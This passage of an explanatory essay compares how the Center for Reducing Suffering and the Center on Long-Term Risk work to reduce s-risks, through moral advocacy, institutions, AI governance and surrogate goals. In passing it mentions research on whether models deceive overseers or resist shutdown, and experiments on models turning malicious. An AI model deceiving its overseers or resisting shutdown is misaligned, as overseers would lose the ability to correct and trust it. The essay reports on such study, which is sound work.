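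Work against AI takeover has a milder version of the same problem. Nobody can observe a takeover that didn't happen, but researchers can test whether today's models deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. CLR's experiments on personas make s-risk research more testable in this way, because researchers can count how often a model turns malicious with and without inoculation prompting. Surrogate goals are much harder to test. An experiment could show that a model responds to a threat against a surrogate goal as it would to a threat against its real goals, but not that a far more capable adversary would choose to threaten the surrogate.

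Ajantaival also reports a reply from Magnus Vinding, who argues that great uncertainty about outcomes need not mean equal uncertainty about strategies, since people in business and politics can recognise some strategies as sound without foreseeing how events will turn out. But people in business find out fairly soon when a strategy has failed and can change it, while researchers on s-risks may never get that feedback. Some of their mistakes could also make matters worse, as a badly designed decoy would if it attracted more threats. CLR planned to hire another researcher for 2026 to work on strategic readiness, including the ways its own proposals could backfire.

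## Work on values and institutions

In *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021), CRS co-founder Tobias Baumann argues that the values of future decision-makers probably matter more than anything else to how the future goes. For example, a lab that doesn't believe its AI systems can suffer has little reason to pay for safeguards against their suffering. Baumann ranks politics second.

### Widening the moral circle

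Moral circle expansion is the effort to extend moral concern to more beings, such as animals and possibly sentient AI systems. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of an AI that handles insurance claims, and each copy feels something like distress when claims pile up. If everyone thinks of the copies as software, the company loses no money from their distress and nobody looks for it. If enough customers, engineers and legislators already believe that a sentient program would matter morally, someone may fund research into signs of distress, and a law may require the company to act on the results. Such a law is easier to pass before industries depend on the cheap labour.

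In the Sentientism podcast interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, Baumann said that people could create large numbers of artificial minds "without any sort of voice to represent them", and pointed to how humanity treats animals. In the journal article *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez argue for prioritizing this strategy because a lack of moral consideration could harm an astronomical number of future beings.

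Concern for AI welfare is less eccentric than it was. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he said publicly that the company's chatbot had become sentient. In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues urged people to treat AI welfare as a real research and policy question, even though nobody knows which systems, if any, deserve concern. The Center for Reducing Suffering now says the topic is fast becoming mainstream, but that many people who accept some concern for AI systems think giving them rights goes too far.

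New attitudes may not last. Suppose half of what a campaign achieves disappears every 25 years. An eighth of the effect would remain after 75 years, and less than half a percent after 200. But if AI locked in society's values 25 years after the campaign, half of the effect would become permanent. Baumann argues that moral advocacy is a better way to influence the future if a lock-in is likely than if values will keep drifting, and that it is urgent only if the lock-in or some other pivotal event is coming soon. Otherwise, advocates could spend the time learning more and leave the campaigning to their successors.

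An early lock-in could also make the wrong values permanent. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that an AI faithfully aligned with today's values might preserve today's moral blind spots. On this view, the company's claims-handling AIs could go on suffering because successful alignment had preserved values that disregard their suffering.

Advocacy can also provoke a backlash. Campaigners who demanded the vote for chatbots, for example, might make the subject look ridiculous or turn it into a fight between political parties. Baumann advises against very controversial tactics because a backlash could be permanent, and because severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself lead to an s-risk. CRS recommends staying out of party politics for these reasons. That is sensible, but campaigners don't fully control whether their cause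 becomes partisan, because large companies will look for political allies once rules on digital minds cost them money.

Even a popular campaign could have bad effects. In the earlier example of the guardian and the raider, the raider threatened sentient beings because the guardian cared about them. If powerful agents come to care about more kinds of beings, their enemies have more potential hostages.

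Caring about a being also doesn't ensure that it is treated well. Baumann's interviewer distinguished the ethical mistake of thinking that only humans matter from the factual mistake of thinking that animal farming is humane. A wider moral circle corrects only the ethical mistake. The insurance company might want its AIs to be content and mistakenly believe that they are, especially if it had trained them to say so. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”*, a draft essay, argues that different definitions of the term lead to different priorities, so it recommends looking at the specific consequences for groups such as animals and artificial minds.

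Concern for digital minds could also lead people to create more of them. A society delighted by happy digital minds might make a trillion, and if 1% turned out badly, ten billion would suffer. Partly to counter such downsides, Baumann suggests combining moral circle expansion with work on suffering-focused ethics, whose supporters would worry more about the ten billion. He cites an essay by Brian Tomasik, who thinks promoting these views may be an especially robust strategy but also discusses the danger of a zero-sum contest in which people with other values campaign just as hard in the opposite direction.

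### Better political decisions

Laws and institutions could protect digital workers even if public sympathy for them faded. In its 2026 institutional approach, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that institutional changes tend to outlast the people who make them and that good institutions are useful in many possible futures. This matters to people who cannot predict which technologies will arrive.

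Democracy is the first target because it gives governments feedback. Citizens can complain, sue, publish evidence of abuse and vote leaders out, so a bad policy may end without violence. CRS notes that democracies do better than other countries on civil liberties, health and political violence, and tend to enforce higher standards of animal welfare. Democracies are also richer on average, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from elections. They still have factory farms, and neither chickens nor the insurance company's AIs could vote to change how they are treated. CRS therefore proposes formal mechanisms to represent nonhuman beings and future generations, along with proportional representation, checks on concentrated power and citizens' assemblies.

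Polarisation makes this work harder, and Baumann treats it as a risk factor because tribal politics makes compromise less likely and conflict worse. He lists voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible remedies.

Other reforms aim to improve judgement. CRS wants governments to separate factual assumptions from moral ones in policy proposals, publish long-term forecasts with ranges of uncertainty and try policies on a small scale first. It also favours sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. These clauses guard directly against lock-in, but they can also end good laws, such as one protecting digital workers, if the public has lost interest by the renewal date.

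Baumann also wants to extend the rule of law to conflicts that legislators have not yet imagined. Bans on extortion work fairly well today, but the worst s-risks might arise in wars between AI systems or between distant settlements, where nobody enforces them. Legal scholars could study how to make such bans more robust, and UN conventions could outlaw the use of AI for threats. Baumann calls space "a free-for-all" and would like a framework for governing it before large-scale settlement becomes feasible.

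A more ambitious idea is to distribute technology so that no single actor can cause an s-risk. Baumann admits it is hard to see how anyone would do this. Distributing technology could also work against efforts to prevent conflict, since spreading power creates more pairs of actors that can threaten each other.

### Keeping malevolent people from power

A cruel leader can still take control of good institutions. Baumann and David Althaus define malevolence by psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). According to the summary in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Publications*, they think it would be valuable to develop measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate, and to use them to screen candidates for posts such as head of government or chief executive. Ordinary questionnaires won't work, because a manipulative candidate will answer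 as a kind person would.

Even a test that nobody could fool would make mistakes. Suppose 2% of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would miss four malevolent candidates and flag 16, along with 49 others, so about three-quarters of the people flagged would not be malevolent. That error rate might be acceptable if being flagged only led to a closer look, but not if it led to an automatic ban. A screening law would also need protection from the people it is meant to stop, because a leader who already controls the courts can abolish the test or use it against rivals.

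Still, this is one of the better-targeted proposals. People with very different politics can agree that sadists shouldn't control powerful AI, and the measure would be useful even if s-risks were unlikely. Baumann thinks similar reasoning might apply to AI systems with comparable tendencies, and CLR has since begun to study this possibility in experiments on malicious personas.

### AI rules that count suffering

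AI governance means the laws, policies and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. Most of it concerns harm to humans. Alistair Stewart and Ronen Bar analyzed intergovernmental frameworks and found that the frameworks systematically left out animals' interests. The few mentions of animals mostly treated them as resources or as parts of an ecosystem. Stewart describes the analysis in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, a post on the CRS blog.

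A European Union treaty already requires policymakers to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, including in policy on technology. Stewart therefore proposes that the EU amend its AI Act to name the protection of animals as a core value, add risks to animals to mandatory assessments and ban AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them. Serbia is the only country Stewart knows of whose national AI guidelines mention animal wellbeing. Its 2023 ethical guidelines state that AI systems must be developed in harmony with animal wellbeing, but Stewart calls the wording vague and minimal.

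These rules would cover animals, which European law already recognizes as capable of suffering. Digital minds would be harder to cover because a regulator would first have to decide which systems might be sentient. But a regulator that already assessed harm to animals would have staff and procedures it could adapt if the evidence about AI changed.

*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, also from CRS, proposes a field covering animals, digital minds, war and concentrated power. Its researchers would compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and check whether existing proposals still seem good when the goal is to reduce suffering. For example, if a regulator requires developers to test whether a model will help make biological weapons, a researcher in this field might keep that test and propose another for whether the model will help an extortionist threaten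 to torture simulated people.

Much of the field would overlap with ordinary AI governance, including better monitoring, limits on use and international cooperation. This overlap makes the proposals easier to support, but harder to distinguish from what other researchers already do. The clearest additions concern animals, artificial suffering and the long-term future, which others in AI governance have the least reason to study.

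### CRS's plans and its doubts about AI

In 2021 Baumann listed AI safety as one priority among several and was unsure whether advanced AI would be an exceptionally important way to influence the future. Baumann also made a strong case for capacity building, which means leaving future altruists with more knowledge, better contacts and a stable community. When asked in the Sentientism interview what people could do about s-risks, Baumann gave much the same answer and conceded that it might feel unsatisfactory.

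By December 2026 CRS expected AI and space to be especially important in its near-term work. Its work on them is still mostly a plan to find out what to recommend. Its open questions are a starting point for research into how developments in each area could raise or lower the risk of severe suffering, and CRS expects to make them more specific as it learns more. A working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange is due to start in January 2027. CRS has the equivalent of about three full-time staff and is trying to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers, who would identify and develop interventions in AI or space governance. It has also launched an essay contest on space expansion and future suffering.

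The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has not decided that AI should come first. *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, published by CRS, argues both sides. The case for focusing on AI is that it could let a government, a company or an AI system entrench harmful values, and even without that, it could cause vast suffering through war, factory farming or artificial minds. If there is a chance to steer AI now, waiting could waste that chance.

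The sceptical case begins with doubts about whether current methods will lead to human-level AI. These doubts have quickly become less convincing. When it presents the opposing case, CRS itself cites work by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. That work suggests that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been growing exponentially.

The other doubts apply even if AI progresses quickly, and faster progress makes these problems more urgent but no easier to solve. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build AI whatever a few altruists say, and many other people already work on making it safe. It is also unclear what altruists should ask for, since better alignment might help a malicious user and a pause in development raises its own difficult questions.

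CRS takes a middle position, in which it would take AI seriously without letting it dominate. It would favour general work, such as building the field of suffering-focused AI governance, and support research on neglected subjects such as artificial suffering. It also wants to be ready to act more directly if necessary. The plan's weak point is timing. AI capabilities are growing so fast that a field that takes ten years to build may not be ready until after the decisions it was supposed to influence have been made.

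### How CRS and CLR differ

| | CRS | CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Several, including neglect of beings without a voice, malevolent leaders and escalating conflict | Conflict between AI systems, and AI systems that turn malicious |
| Preferred interventions | Moral advocacy, better institutions, research on AI and space governance | Safe Pareto improvements, experiments on AI personas |
| Breadth | All sentient beings, now and in the long-term future | Mainly worst-case risks from advanced AI |

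The two organisations have much in common. Baumann included research on bargaining in his 2021 list and called surrogate goals particularly promising, and in the interview he mentioned CLR's work on s-risks from AI. CLR also builds capacity. Its *Work with us* page advertises grants, reading courses, funding for independent researchers and a paid summer fellowship.

To deal with uncertainty, CRS looks for changes that would help in many possible futures, while CLR picks a few ways in which AI could cause an s-risk and studies them closely. Which approach is better depends a good deal on timing. If AI companies make the decisive choices within a few years, a policy they can adopt next year is worth more than a slow change in public attitudes. If those choices are several decades away, today's technical proposals may be obsolete, while better institutions could still be useful.

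Oswald-Drummond's documented statements are consistent with the work of both CLR and CRS. On the podcast, Oswald-Drummond supported safeguards that limit the harm from a failed AI, as both organisations do, and counted community building among the benefits of research. Oswald-Drummond's worry about a malevolent operator fits CRS's interest in who holds power. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues only for "some effort" to improve the future if humanity survives. It names no preferred intervention, so this could mean CLR's experiments or CRS's institutional reforms. Oswald-Drummond thanks Althaus for comments on it, but that doesn't amount to endorsing Althaus's proposals on malevolent leaders.

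According to a footnote in the essay, Oswald-Drummond doesn't expect people or their successors to reflect carefully and coordinate on doing the best thing, even in futures that go fairly well. That could be a reason to work on values now, since later generations may not correct our mistakes on their own, or a reason to doubt that moral advocacy will achieve much. Oswald-Drummond draws neither conclusion, and says that the point is open to discussion and that the essay's argument doesn't depend on it. Oswald-Drummond has no recorded disagreement with either organisation.
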